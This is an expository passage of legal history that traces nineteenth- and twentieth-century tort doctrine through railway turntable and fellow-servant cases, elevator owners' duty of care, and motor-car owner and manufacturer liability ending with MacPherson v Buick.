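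Courts that disliked the comparison to bait also worried that it had no clear limit, since children like ponds, trees and piles of timber, and a farmer could not lock all of them. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and New York refused to follow *Stout*. The House of Lords reached a similar result to *Stout* in *Cooke v Midland Great Western Railway of Ireland* (1909), which involved a child hurt on an Irish turntable. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the bait comparison literally. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes denied recovery for two boys who had died in a pool of poisoned water, because nothing showed that the pool itself had drawn them onto the land. American courts later dropped this requirement and asked whether the owner should have expected children to come, which was close to what Hunt had originally asked.

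### The railway as a household

The first recorded English suit by a servant against his master over an injury at work, *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), involved a butcher's van rather than a railway. Charles Priestley's employer, Fowler, had sent him out with a load of meat when the overloaded van gave way and Priestley broke his thigh. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger warned that the principle of holding the master liable would carry the judges "to an alarming extent", since a master would then also have to pay when the chambermaid put a servant in a damp bed or the cook left the copper pans dirty. He added that a servant who did not like the risk could refuse the job.

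Courts soon drew a rule for railways from Abinger's household analogy. Under the fellow-servant rule, which the English called common employment, an employer was not liable when one of his employees carelessly injured another.

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Railroad. In 1837 a switchman left a switch in the wrong position, the engine came off the track, and Farwell lost his right hand. A passenger on the same train could have recovered damages from the company, but in *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester* (1842), Shaw, the judge who would later uphold the fire statute, ruled that Farwell could not. He gave two main reasons. The first was that Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had as a machinist, and the law presumed that the wage covered the danger. The second was that employees could watch one another and report carelessness as well as the company could.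 Farwell's lawyer argued that a driver and a switchman worked in different departments and could not watch each other, but Shaw thought a court could never draw the line between departments.

That practical worry about where to draw the line does not answer the lawyer's point. The advice to keep an eye on one's colleagues makes sense in a kitchen, but an engine driver at speed could not inspect a switch before he reached it.

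The household comparison also gave workers a servant's share of the risk without the support that masters owed their servants. Oliphant draws on the legal historian Brian Simpson, who found that masters had to give live-in servants board, lodging and pay until the end of the agreed term, even if an accident had disabled them. Railways and factories hired people by the day or the month and owed them no such support. The other support had been parish relief, which after 1834 the law offered only inside the workhouse. In 1850 the English courts applied the fellow-servant rule to a railwayman killed in a collision between two of his employer's trains, so his family could not claim under the new Fatal Accidents Act.

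Two further defences stopped many of the claims that remained. Under assumption of risk, a worker who stayed in a job he knew was dangerous was treated as having accepted the danger. Under contributory negligence, any carelessness of his own that helped cause the accident defeated his whole claim. Together with the fellow-servant rule, these defences became known as the "unholy trinity".

Miners' unions challenged the fellow-servant rule in court and lost, but they did better after Parliament gave more workers the vote in 1867. The first trade unionists entered the Commons in 1874, and an Act of 1880 limited the rule in certain situations. The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 entitled workers injured on railways, in factories, in mines and in a few other workplaces to half their previous earnings, up to £1 a week, whoever was to blame, unless the injured worker was guilty of serious and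 wilful misconduct. Parliament extended the scheme to other jobs in 1906 but did not abolish the fellow-servant rule until 1948.

In the United States, Congress ended the fellow-servant rule for railroad workers in interstate commerce in 1908, though they still had to prove negligence. New York passed a compulsory compensation law for dangerous trades in 1910, and a railway switchman named Earl Ives claimed under it. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911), the state's highest court struck the law down, holding that making an employer pay without fault took his property unlawfully. Voters then amended the state constitution and the legislature passed a new law, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1917 in a case against the New York Central railroad. By then most states had such schemes. Most American workers gave up their right to sue their employers in return for compensation, while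 English workers kept theirs. The loss of that right mattered again when factories brought in robots.

### Did the judges spare industry?

Historians have argued for half a century about why so many of these people lost. Morton Horwitz holds that eighteenth-century American law presumed compensation for harm, and that judges moved to negligence in the decades before the Civil War in order to subsidise new industry. Gifford sets out the evidence for this view. State legislatures had openly helped canals with monopolies and public debt, but giving railroads cash would have meant higher taxes, and a legislature that raised taxes for business might later raise them for the poor. Changing legal doctrine moved the cost to the injured without a vote. Lawrence Friedman agrees about the effect but doesn't think judges conspired to produce it. He thinks judges like Shaw shared the general enthusiasm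 for railroads, and that it can hardly be a coincidence that so many new rules favoured industry.

Gary Schwartz read the tort cases of New Hampshire and California and found that courts there were reluctant to accept that economic reasons justified a danger, applied negligence law generously to plaintiffs, and often let them win against railroads and other new enterprises. He also found elements of negligence law from before 1830, so the later change was less of a revolution. Gifford replies that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where the economy and the law were changing fastest. Schwartz himself later became wary of sweeping statements about how new the law was.

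Gifford's explanation, as with the passenger cases, is that the machines themselves caused the change. He puts the toll on American railroads in the 1890s at about 6,000 deaths and 40,000 injuries a year. He treats other explanations, such as the spread of liberal ideas about individual freedom or the arrival of specialist injury lawyers, as largely effects of industrialisation. His account is closer to Horwitz's than it may seem. Both say judges protected railroads from liability the judges thought too large, but they disagree about whether the judges meant to favour one class over another.

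The workers' cases are the best evidence for the subsidy theory. Abinger and Shaw said openly that consequences mattered, and the fellow-servant rule they made saved the railways a lot of money. But the employer in Abinger's case was a butcher, not a railway. Oliphant doubts the theory for England because many judges came from landed families with little liking for industry, and many of the principles they applied were older than the Industrial Revolution. He also thinks Horwitz is wrong about the starting point, since most victims before the Industrial Revolution had recovered nothing.

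The fire cases fit the subsidy theory less well. Bramwell wanted railways to pay for every wood they burned. Other English judges interpreted Parliament's permission in the companies' favour, and scholars have disagreed sharply over whether Parliament or the judges were responsible. The economist Ronald Coase blamed government, since Parliament had given the companies their powers and left the law as it was. Simpson replied that judges had invented the defence and that Parliament's silence proved nothing. Wilde's reading of the debates partly supports Coase, because railway interests were well represented in Parliament and knew how much the existing law favoured them.

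Technology alone cannot account for the difference between Farwell and Hart, since the engines were much the same. Within five years, the same judge in the same state denied compensation to an engine driver who had lost a hand and made a railroad pay for a house that no one had carelessly burned. A statute made the railroad liable in Hart. A legislature of 1840 listened to property owners along the line, while workers got their own statute only once they had more political weight. That explanation suits America better than England, where landowners filled both Houses of Parliament but did not get their £100 in compensation until 1905.

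## Elevators: a vertical railway or part of a building, 1880s to 1960s

On the railways, a victim's relationship to the company decided most cases. A passenger could win damages for a derailment when the engine driver could not. The relationship between an elevator's owner and its riders was harder to classify. An elevator carried people, as a train did, but it ran inside a private building, its riders paid no fare, and its owner was a landlord, hotelkeeper or shopkeeper whose main business was something else. If the elevator counted as a vertical railway, the owner owed riders the highest care, but if it counted as part of the building, like the stairs or the boiler, he owed them only the ordinary care expected of anyone who invited people onto his property.

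### From the coach to the hoist

On 23 December 1878, the partners who ran a San Francisco store asked a customer named Treadwell to ride their hydraulic elevator from the third floor down to the street. The elevator fell into the basement and broke his left leg at the ankle. He spent three months in bed and four more on crutches, and the leg stayed shorter than the other.

In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), the partners sued over an elevator accident wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that they were not liable for a flaw in a piston rod if an ordinary careful examination would have missed it. The judge instead required an examination by the best known tests that were reasonably practicable, and the California Supreme Court upheld his instruction. Justice Thornton had "no doubt" that the partners were carriers of passengers, and he used coach and railway cases, including *Ingalls*, *Derby*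 and *Hegeman*, to determine the standard of care they owed.

Besides a higher standard of care, the comparison gave Treadwell the coach passenger's presumption of negligence, so the partners had to prove that they were not at fault. As in *Hegeman*, they were also liable for any carelessness by the maker. Thornton reasoned that a rider had no privity with the maker, whereas the owner had chosen the maker and could bargain for protection. He took this argument from an English case about a grandstand that collapsed at a race course, in which the judge had also compared the owner of the stand to a carrier of passengers.

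Thornton likened an elevator to a coach mainly because riders "are hoisted vertically" and cannot help themselves if the machinery breaks. He added that old and infirm people used elevators every day and that owners installed them for profit. He then stated a principle that would reach well beyond transport, covering any business in which people submit their bodies to someone else's control at some risk to life or limb.

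The same year, a hotel elevator in Minnesota fell because its cable broke. The hotel's owner argued that a machine used safely for years could be presumed safe. Chief Justice Gilfillan, in *Goodsell v. Taylor* (1889), replied that nobody may assume a machine will never give way just because it never has. The jurors had handled a piece of the broken cable, and a witness thought anyone who looked properly could have seen the wear. Gilfillan called the relation between owner and rider "similar to" the one between a common carrier and its passenger, and put the burden of disproving fault on the owner.

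In Cincinnati a man named Marker was stepping into an office elevator when, by his account, the attendant started it too soon. He lost his balance, fell through the open doorway and became wedged between the car and the floor above. A first jury found for the landlord, Mitchell, but the judge set that verdict aside as against the weight of the evidence. A second jury awarded Marker $2,250. Mitchell's lawyers argued that even if the carrier rule governed the machinery, it did not govern how an employee handled it. Taft, the future President, pointed out in *Marker v. Mitchell* (1893) that *Stokes v. Saltonstall* had been about a drunk coachman rather than a broken coach. He upheld the verdict on condition that Marker accept $1,500. The federal appeals court affirmed in *Mitchell v. Marker* (1894), seeing no difference in principle between carrying people horizontally and vertically.

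Oliver Sollitt, a Chicago tenant, benefited most from the rule. On 19 May 1893 he entered an elevator on the tenth floor of his office building. A pipe burst, releasing the water that controlled the car's speed, and the car dropped from about the sixth floor until safety clamps caught it four feet above the ground floor. Sollitt's lawyers proved the fall and the injury and produced some evidence of overloading, but offered nothing about how the machinery worked. In *Hartford Deposit Co. v. Sollitt* (1898), Chief Justice Phillips held that the fall was itself evidence of carelessness in the running, repair or construction of the elevator, and Sollitt kept his $1,000 in damages.

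The judges in all four cases compared elevator riders to railway passengers, since both entrust their safety to machinery they can neither inspect nor control, and to whoever runs it. The danger in an elevator came from height instead of speed. It is less clear how much the analogy affected these verdicts. The worn cable and the hasty attendant look like carelessness by any standard, so Goodsell and Marker might well have won against an ordinary landlord. The presumption mattered more for Sollitt, who had much less evidence.

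### Three rulings in 1901

By 1901 the vertical railway analogy seemed likely to prevail, and Illinois courts had already adopted it. Samuel Ford worked for a glass company on the sixth floor of a Chicago building and was riding the freight elevator when it fell. In *Springer v. Ford* (1901) Justice Hand described it as "well settled" that people who run elevators in buildings are common carriers of passengers. Ford had paid no fare, but Hand treated the tenant's rent as payment for the rides. An unexplained break in the machinery raised a presumption of negligence against the landlord, Warren Springer. Springer's lease with the glass company excused him from liability for failing to repair the elevator, but Hand held that this did not bind Ford, who had not signed it.

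In the narrower Massachusetts case, the administrator of a dead person's estate sued a landlord under a state statute on "common carriers of passengers". Chief Justice Holmes (1901), in *Seaver v. Bradley*, ruled that the statute did not cover the owner of an office elevator. He reasoned that a common carrier has to serve anyone who asks, while this landlord could have shut the elevator door in the passenger's face without owing him anything. He added that an ordinary speaker of English would not use those words for a landlord who ran an elevator to attract tenants. Holmes said that he was deciding only what the words meant, and he left open whether a landlord might owe a railway's degree of care without being a common carrier. He therefore did not reject the higher duty, though lawyers sometimes contrast *Seaver* with the Illinois cases as if he had.

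New York's highest court refused to hold landlords to the higher duty of care that railroads owed. On 6 December 1898, Walter Griffen took an elevator down from the eighth floor of a New York office building. The car descended unusually fast, ran past the basement and hit the bumpers. Iron counterweights of forty to sixty pounds each then fell through its roof, and one struck him on the head and killed him. The trial judge told the jury that the landlord, Manice, owed the same care as a railroad, and Griffen's estate won at trial.

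In *Griffen v. Manice* (1901), Judge Cullen ordered a new trial. He agreed that the direction of travel made no difference, but Manice was not a common carrier and did not charge directly for the ride. Cullen compared the elevator with other dangerous things in a modern building, such as the steam boiler, the electric wiring and the open hatchway, for which owners owed only reasonable care. He expected inventors to add more such devices to buildings, and he thought it impracticable to set a different degree of duty for each. A railway's duty would require every owner to install the newest elevator and hire the most skilful attendants, even in a small building or a private house where a servant ran the elevator between other jobs. He said that ordinary care already required more precautions where there was more danger, just as a sensible man locks up his jewellery but leaves his furniture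 out.

Cullen's comparison to boilers fairly answers Thornton's very broad principle, but it is less convincing against the narrower analogy, because people near a boiler do not rely on it to lift them eighty feet off the ground. Cullen also remarked that anyone dissatisfied with ordinary care could take the stairs, but this was a poor alternative for directors who met on the eighth floor. Judge Bartlett, dissenting, thought that landlords who could not rent tall buildings without elevators should owe the same care as carriers.

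Cullen did side with the estate on *res ipsa loquitur*. Manice's lawyers argued that the doctrine applied only where the defendant was a carrier or held the plaintiff's goods, or where the accident happened on a public road. Cullen held that it depended on the kind of accident, not the relationship between the parties. If a train passenger strikes the seat in front, that alone is not evidence of negligence, but if he strikes it because two trains have collided, the jury may infer negligence. Earlier New York decisions had allowed the inference when a building fell into the street and refused it when a flywheel burst, since flywheels often burst for reasons nobody could discover. Cullen thought it plain that counterweights do not ordinarily fall out of their frame if the machinery is in order and properly run. Five of the seven judges supported ordinary care, and a different group of five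 supported the inference.

The three rulings left injured riders in quite different positions:

| Court | Care the owner owed | What the injured side had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, *Springer v. Ford* | The highest care, as a common carrier | That the rider was there lawfully and the machinery broke. The owner then had to explain. |
| New York, Cullen in *Griffen* | Ordinary care | That such accidents do not ordinarily happen if owners take care. The jury could then infer negligence. |
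| Massachusetts, Holmes in *Seaver* | Not decided | No evidence would do under the carriers' statute, because an elevator owner was not a common carrier. |

### How much the analogy changed

The retrial in *Griffen* is close to a controlled test, since only the rule and the evidence changed. Manice had offered no evidence at the first trial. At the second, he showed that a reputable dealer had installed the elevator, that both automatic safety devices had worked, and that an inspector had passed the machinery a few hours before the accident. The power had kept running after the car reached the bottom, and no witness could explain why. The estate's own expert had never heard of such an accident and could not suggest any precaution that would have prevented it.

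The second jury also found for the estate. This time the trial judge threw out the verdict and dismissed the case, and an appeal court agreed by three votes to two. McLaughlin (1902), in *Griffen v. Manice*, asked how the trial judge could have done anything else if Manice owed only ordinary care. The lower standard seems not to have affected the jury's decision, but it gave the judges a reason to overrule it.

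It is uncertain whether the estate would have won under the Illinois rule. Even a carrier did not have to adopt precautions that nobody had yet invented, and Manice had strong evidence on that point. But if Manice had been treated as a carrier, *Hegeman* would have stopped him from relying on his dealer's reputation. An Illinois judge would probably have left the question to the jury, and two juries had already decided it against Manice. New York kept to its rule. In *Hubener v. Heide*, an appeal court ordered a new trial because an elevator owner owed only ordinary or reasonable care.

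A rider could also lose in a state that had adopted the carrier rule. In Iowa, a woman named Monaghan was the only passenger in an office elevator when she fell into its open, ungated doorway and the rising car crushed her head against the structure above. The attendant, the only witness, said the car had been moving smoothly. Justice Salinger (1918), in *Monaghan v. Equitable Life Ins*, accepted that the owner owed a carrier's care, but held that there was no presumption against the owner until something showed that the car had thrown her. Her lawyer had rested the whole case on that claim. Justice Weaver, dissenting with one colleague, thought the holding absurd. He argued that the owner had to explain because the moving car had killed a passenger in the owner's charge. He called the carrier rule settled in most of the country and cited decisions from California, Illinois, Missouri, Alabama,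 Kentucky, Minnesota and Pennsylvania.

In all these cases, the standard of care mattered less than who had to explain an accident that nobody understood. Cullen's decision narrowed the gap by giving the New York rider the inference of negligence without treating the elevator as a railway. But New York judges could still decide that the owner had explained enough, and they were more willing to do so when he owed only ordinary care.

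### Freight elevators and the people who worked in the building

Springer's lawyer argued more specifically that because the building had a passenger elevator, anyone who chose the freight elevator did so at his own risk. Hand answered with a more precise railway analogy. Illinois courts had already held that someone lawfully riding a freight train, such as a drover travelling with his cattle, was a passenger. A freight train was rougher and more dangerous than a passenger train, but its crew could be just as careful. Hand saw no reason to treat freight elevators differently. Ford could therefore prove that tenants' employees customarily rode with their goods, because the custom helped show that he was there lawfully.

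Bridget McDonough, aged sixteen, worked in the fifth-floor fur department of a wholesale firm in St. Paul. On 7 May 1892 she was riding up on the freight elevator, an open platform with posts and a couple of narrow boards for sides, when her foot caught on a timber projecting into the shaft. Gilfillan records in *McDonough v. Lanpher* (1893) that a jury awarded her $1,250. The trial judge had told the jury that if the firm knowingly let people use the elevator as a passenger elevator, it owed them the highest human skill and foresight.

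Gilfillan reversed. He suspected that "some indefiniteness" in *Goodsell*, his own opinion from four years earlier, had misled the judge. He held that the firm owed McDonough the ordinary prudence a master owed a servant, and that she had been a servant from the moment she entered the building, whether she walked up or rode. He relied on cases about railway workers who travelled to work on company trains. Courts had disagreed about whether those men were passengers, but more had decided that they were not.

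Gilfillan justified the distinction by reasoning that a passenger cannot find out whether the carrier's machinery is sound, while a servant often can and has to notice whatever is open to ordinary observation. This was not generally true of elevators, because a fur worker knew no more about cables and brakes than a customer did, though it may have been true of a narrow gap that anyone could see from the platform. Illinois made the same exception, according to *Steiskal v. Marshall Field and Co*, which noted that a carrier's duties did not extend to the operator's own employees riding in the course of their work. Ford and McDonough were both workers riding freight elevators, but Ford was a passenger because the glass company paid his wages and the landlord ran the elevator, while McDonough was a servant because her employer also ran the elevator.

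### When the attendant left

In the cases so far, the owner, as employer, paid for an attendant's carelessness. An automatic elevator had no attendant, so the rider was the only person at the controls who could be careless. The rider pressed a button, the car came, and locks were meant to keep the shaft door shut unless the car was behind it.

An elevator crushed Mrs Ross while she was visiting a Louisiana hospital. A nurse had shown her which button to press. Mrs Ross said that the car stopped at the first floor and then sank towards the basement while she struggled with the shaft door, but another witness was positive that it never stopped. Sommerville (1917), in *Ross v. Sisters of Charity of Incarnate Word*, held that the hospital owed her a carrier's care, although it might not be a carrier in the sense of having to serve the public. But it did not have to provide an attendant, because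 the elevator was so simple that a child could safely work it. He thought that Mrs Ross had probably tried to get out while the car was moving, and that if she had pressed the wrong button, that was her own fault too. The court kept the carrier analogy, but she still lost because, without an attendant, she was responsible for mistakes in working the elevator.

A boy in Seattle had more success in court. On 2 December 1925 John Moohr, aged twelve, went to see a friend at an apartment house. He put his bag in the automatic elevator and left the inner door open, which he knew should keep the car in place, while he went back to speak to two girls. About a minute later he opened the shaft door and stepped in, but the car had risen about four feet and he fell to the bottom of the shaft. The owner's lawyers argued that negligence could not be inferred because the boy had been operating the elevator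 himself.

Justice Parker (1927), in *Moohr v. Victoria Investment Co*, rejected this. The boy had followed the owner's posted directions. According to these, the car would not move unless all the doors were shut, and a rider could open the shaft door when the car had stopped at the floor. A door that opened was therefore an assurance that the car was there, and the jury had to decide whether he should have looked as well. There was some evidence that the elevator had malfunctioned before and that an employee knew of it. The lawyers also compared the boy to a guest in someone's motor car, who could recover in Washington only for gross negligence. Parker replied that the boy was suing the landlord, not the friend's mother who had welcomed him. The landlord had a duty to keep the elevator safe "as for hire".

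Parker reached that duty through the law of landlord and tenant, without calling the landlord a common carrier. Another Seattle boy caught his foot in the folding gate of an automatic elevator in April 1925, and his lawyers argued that the owner was in effect an insurer. Justice French rejected that argument and approved an instruction about the care that a landlord owed his tenants, and the boy lost. Yet in *Davis v. Burke*, which concerned an elevator with an attendant, Washington's judges repeated their earlier statement that an elevator operator was a common carrier. Neither judge in the automatic cases gave the lack of an attendant as his reason for not using the carrier analogy, and Parker's duty of safe maintenance "as for hire" was not far from a carrier's duty.

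Elsewhere, courts mostly kept their old rules. New York had required reasonable care for elevators with attendants, and *Lyon v. Queensboro Corp* applied the same standard to the doors, gates and shaft of an automatic apartment elevator that had injured a nine-year-old. An Ohio appeals court still classed the passenger elevator as a common carrier in *Norman v. Thomas Emery's Sons, Inc* (1966). California plaintiffs' lawyers still cite *Treadwell*, and Advocate Magazine's *Elevators and escalators* applies it to shopping-mall escalators on the theory that the mall profits from each free ride. A Maryland appeals court addressed the standard of care directly in *Johns Hopkins Hospital v. Correia* (2007), after a mechanical defect stopped a hospital elevator suddenly and injured a passenger. The hospital, which had received 32 complaints about that elevator in six months, wanted a lower standard.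 The court found "no principled reason" to reduce an owner's duty merely because the technology had improved, and it affirmed the verdict for the passenger.

Courts came to rely on the inference of negligence in many cases where they had once relied on the carrier analogy. The inference requires that the defendant control the thing that caused the harm, so when an elevator had no attendant, courts had to decide who controlled it while a stranger pressed its buttons. The California Supreme Court answered most clearly in *Haag v. Harris* (1935). Titus Haag, a tenant's guest, opened the shaft door of an automatic apartment elevator and fell in. The court held that the owners controlled the machine. It distinguished an earlier case in which a man had been crushed while apparently holding the starting lever of a freight lift. Pressing a button for a ride did not amount to running the machine.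 An inspector had tested the lock two days before the accident and found it in good order, and others found it working afterwards. Such evidence had ended a New York case in 1902, but in California it was only something for the jury to weigh, and Haag got a new trial.

### Owner, maintenance firm and maker

Injured people nearly always sued the owner first, since the owner had invited them in and controlled the building. Owners then tried to pass the cost to the firm that serviced the elevator. In *Otis Elevator Co. v. Embert* (Maryland Court of Appeals, 1951), a passenger had sued a building company, which brought Otis into the suit for breaking its maintenance contract. In *Arntsen v. Sram Realty Corp*, where a self-service elevator's door had opened on an empty shaft, the owner made a similar claim against its service company.

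A rider could also recover from both the building's owner and the elevator company. In the New York Appellate Division's *Harrington v. Kedem Realty Corp* (1961), both defendants knew that the elevator had not been stopping level with the floor. A city code required them to keep every part in working order, so Monica Harrington did not have to prove exactly what had gone wrong. The judges affirmed her judgment against both defendants and made the elevator company pay the owner's costs. This fits a common arrangement in which the owner is liable to the rider, and the contractor repays the owner if it failed to do the work it had promised.

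Elevator makers mostly entered these suits as service contractors. David Swann sued an owner, a building manager and the Dover Elevator Company, alleging both bad maintenance and a defective product, but he dropped the product claim before trial (Bishop 1993, *Swann v. Prudential Insurance Co. of America*). After an elevator had been used and repaired for years, neglect was usually easier to prove than a factory defect.

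A contractor who maintained an elevator did not always take on the carrier's duty of care. According to Lexplug's *Murphy v. Montgomery Elevator Co*, a summary for law students, a Washington appeals court refused to apply either the carrier standard or the inference of negligence to a firm with a limited service contract. A landlord who bought only limited servicing could therefore still owe riders more care than the contractor did.

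## Motor cars as wild beasts, and how the maker became liable, 1842 to 1965

Unlike a push-button elevator, a motor car had a driver, but suits over cars, and over the coaches and boilers before them, produced the rule that courts later applied to machines with nobody in charge. A careless driver clearly had to pay. But the driver was often a chauffeur, a son or a friend with little money, so injured people looked for someone richer to sue, and the obvious person was the car's owner.

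### The ferocious automobile

About seven in the evening on 25 September 1905, children were skating on Washington Street in Atlanta when a car came down the road at speed and killed one of them, Branch Lewis Jr. According to his mother's petition, the driver, Percy Pybus, was nineteen, inexperienced and unlicensed. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, who kept it at a garage in the city, and his son Clinton had let Pybus take it.

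Mrs Lewis sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage, arguing that they had made Pybus their agent by letting him take the car. In *Lewis v. Amorous*, Powell (1907) rejected this as a plain non sequitur, because a man who borrows a car is not working for its owner. Her lawyers also asked the Georgia Court of Appeals to class cars with ferocious animals. If the law treated a car like a bear, its owner would be strictly liable, almost regardless of who had let it out.

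Judge Powell made fun of the idea. Georgia paid its judges too little for many of them to own a car, he wrote, but some had ridden in one and found that it often would not move at all. He also argued that a car is usually harmless until a person intervenes, so the danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them". Unlike an escaped bear, a car of 1905 could not hurt someone without a person's help. This reasoning depends on there being a driver, however, and scholars have since compared self-driving cars to animals, chiefly horses.

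The lawyers also argued from the turntable cases. Powell was willing to suppose that a car might tempt people as a turntable did, but Pybus was old enough to know better. Powell thought Pybus's own choices had caused the boy's death, not the leaving of a car where Pybus could take it. A criminal court had already convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter for those choices.

Other courts had reached similar results. In the Iowa case of *Reynolds v. Buck*, a car dealer's son, who clerked in the shop, took a car out on a holiday to give a young lady a ride and frightened a horse, which injured the plaintiff. The dealer did not have to pay. In *Berman v. Schultz*, in New York, two small boys started a parked car and it hit a wagon. The judges held that an owner who had turned off the power and put on the brake did not also have to chain his car to a post.

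Courts applied the old rule for coachmen to chauffeurs, so the owner was liable if the chauffeur was on the owner's business. The parties could still dispute whether a detour counted as the owner's business. One owner told his driver to repair a car and bring it from Atlantic City to Philadelphia. While waiting for the ferry, the driver took someone about a mile back up the road and hit a horse and buggy. A federal court held that the owner was not liable.

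Florida's supreme court went partway towards the animal rule in *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920). It called a car in operation a dangerous instrumentality, so an owner who lent one had to pay if the borrower drove carelessly. Unlike someone injured by a bear, the victim still had to prove carelessness. Florida has kept this rule. Most other states left the matter to their legislatures. Powell pointed out that a British Act of 1903 already made people who permitted certain illegal uses of a car responsible along with the driver, and that Georgia had nothing like it. New York passed a law in 1924 making owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drove with their permission.

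Legislators had strong reasons to act. Mobs attacked cars in New York City at least thirteen times in 1904, and police had to protect motorists on several streets (Pearl 2020, *Hands Off the Wheel*). Connecticut had passed the first state motor law in 1901. Other states followed with licences and traffic rules, and by 1907 there were so many different laws that the car industry was asking Congress for a single federal one. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory for car owners from 1927, and Britain did the same by an Act of 1930. Courts settled on ordinary negligence by the driver as the basis for liability, and legislatures made it more likely that someone could pay the damages.

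### Winterbottom's coach

None of this helped if the driver had done nothing wrong and the car was faulty. The injured person then had to sue the maker. The main obstacle was privity, the requirement of a direct contract, which lawyers traced to an accident with a mail coach.

On 8 August 1840 a mail coach broke down on the road to Holyhead and threw its driver, Winterbottom, laming him for life. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. Winterbottom worked for a different firm, which had contracted to provide the horses and drivers. In the Court of Exchequer's *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), Wright's lawyer argued that if the driver could sue through a chain of three contracts, others could sue through a chain of any length, and everyone hurt in the recent railway disaster at Versailles could sue the maker of the broken axle. Winterbottom's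 lawyer replied that a soldier injured when a badly made musket burst could surely sue the contractor who made it, because the government would have bought it for soldiers to use.

Lord Abinger worried about where liability would end, as he had with his examples of damp beds and copper pans in the butcher's van case five years earlier. He reasoned that if Winterbottom could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by injured by an overturning coach, with no limit to the "absurd and outrageous consequences". Baron Alderson thought that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, there was no reason not to go fifty. Baron Rolfe admitted that the result was hard on Winterbottom.

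The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges ruled on the written claim alone, before anyone had proved what was wrong with the coach. The claim rested on Wright's promise to keep the coach in repair, and nobody had accused him of building it badly. But manufacturers were still able to use the decision because Abinger's language was so broad.

### Poison, boilers, scaffolds and coffee urns

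In New York, Mary Ann Thomas fell ill and her doctor prescribed extract of dandelion. Her husband bought a jar from a druggist in Cazenovia, but it held belladonna, a deadly poison that looks, smells and tastes much like dandelion extract. It gave her spasms and put her life in danger for a while. Winchester, a dealer in New York City, had sold the jar under the wrong label to another druggist, who sold it to the one in Cazenovia. A jury awarded $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*.

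Ruggles, in *Thomas v Winchester*, upheld the award without rejecting *Winterbottom*, which he supported with his own example. If A builds a wagon carelessly and sells it to B, who sells it to C, who hires it out to D, then D cannot sue A when it overturns, because A's duty came only from his contract with B. Ruggles thought that labelling poison as medicine put life in imminent danger in a way that careless wagon building did not. Winchester had also sold to a dealer, who was very unlikely to take the medicine himself. Ruggles compared Winchester to the owner of a loaded gun who hands it to a child, and to the careless carter in *Lynch v Nurdin*, the English precedent for the turntable case.

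For the next sixty years, lawyers argued over whether a product was more like the poison or the wagon. Early decisions favoured makers. When a small balance wheel on a circular saw broke after five years, the maker was not liable to the man who had leased the saw. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's property, but its maker was not liable to the neighbour because the buyer had tested and accepted the boiler. It is hard to see why a mislabelled jar of poison is more dangerous than a badly made boiler, and writers on negligence criticised the decision.

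In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), a contractor had put up a ninety-foot scaffold for a painting firm, and one of the firm's painters fell to his death. Although a scaffold is not meant to hurt anyone, the court held the contractor liable because he knew that workmen would stand on it and that it would be a trap if he built it badly. The court later did the same with bottles of aerated water that burst and, in *Statler v. Ray* (1909), with a large coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. By then the exception for things dangerous in themselves included things that were dangerous only if badly made, which is true of a wagon.

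These cases interested Levi because the judges kept using the words "imminently dangerous" as they applied them to different things, so each judge could say that he was only following *Thomas*.

### The wheel on MacPherson's Buick

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady. He was driving at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company of Flint, Michigan. None of the 80,000 wheels Imperial had supplied to Buick had previously proved to have defective wood. Buick had not tested the wheel that failed, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the fault.

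Buick's lawyer relied on the idea that had helped car owners against the animal analogy. An automobile, he argued in the New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916), is not an inherently dangerous article. The trial judge had told the jury the same thing. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, accepted that a well-built car is not dangerous and held Buick liable anyway, because the question was what the car would do if Buick built it carelessly. His test had these parts:

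- The product is reasonably certain to put life and limb in peril if someone makes it negligently. A mere possibility of danger is not enough.
- The maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it.
- Those people will use it without testing it again.

A maker of such a product must make it carefully, whether or not it has a contract with the user. The Buick had three seats and could go fifty miles an hour, and the dealer who bought it was the person least likely to ride in it. Cardozo thought it would be odd if the law protected only the dealer.

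He also wrote that "precedents drawn from the days of travel by stage coach do not fit" modern travel. The principle that the danger must be imminent stayed the same, he said, but the things it covered would change with people's needs. He instead compared the car to a defective railroad engine. Like the judges who had decided *Hegeman* in 1855, he held that a company could not rely on its supplier's good name when a simple test would have found the flaw. He left open whether the wheel maker could also be liable.

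Chief Judge Bartlett dissented. He said that at eight miles an hour, a bad wheel on a car was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage, and everyone agreed that a carriage maker owed no duty to people who had not bought from him. If stagecoach rules were out of date, he thought the legislature should change them. He had a fair point on the precedents, because MacPherson was in much the same position as D in Ruggles's wagon example. Cardozo's best reply was that the wagon was only an illustration, and that the court had already gone beyond it by holding the makers of a scaffold and an urn liable.

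Historians disagree about how much *MacPherson* changed. In the usual account, privity protected manufacturers almost completely until Cardozo removed that protection. *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* argues that American courts had generally held makers liable for negligence all along. It counts 110 state cases before 1916 that mention *Winterbottom*, of which only 25 concerned products. In 14 of those 25, the court refused to let privity block the claim, including every case about a mass-produced product that hurt someone outside work.

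The count is small and depends on which cases are included. It puts *Hegeman* on the privity side, although the passenger sued the railroad rather than the axle maker, and won. It omits *Losee*, one of the best-known decisions in favour of a maker, because that decision did not cite *Winterbottom*. Even so, the figures show that privity was a much weaker defence than textbooks suggest. But Bartlett and several federal judges believed it was the general rule, and it protected Cadillac in a federal appeals court in 1915, in a case that also involved a bad wheel. The same court reversed its position in 1919, after *MacPherson*.

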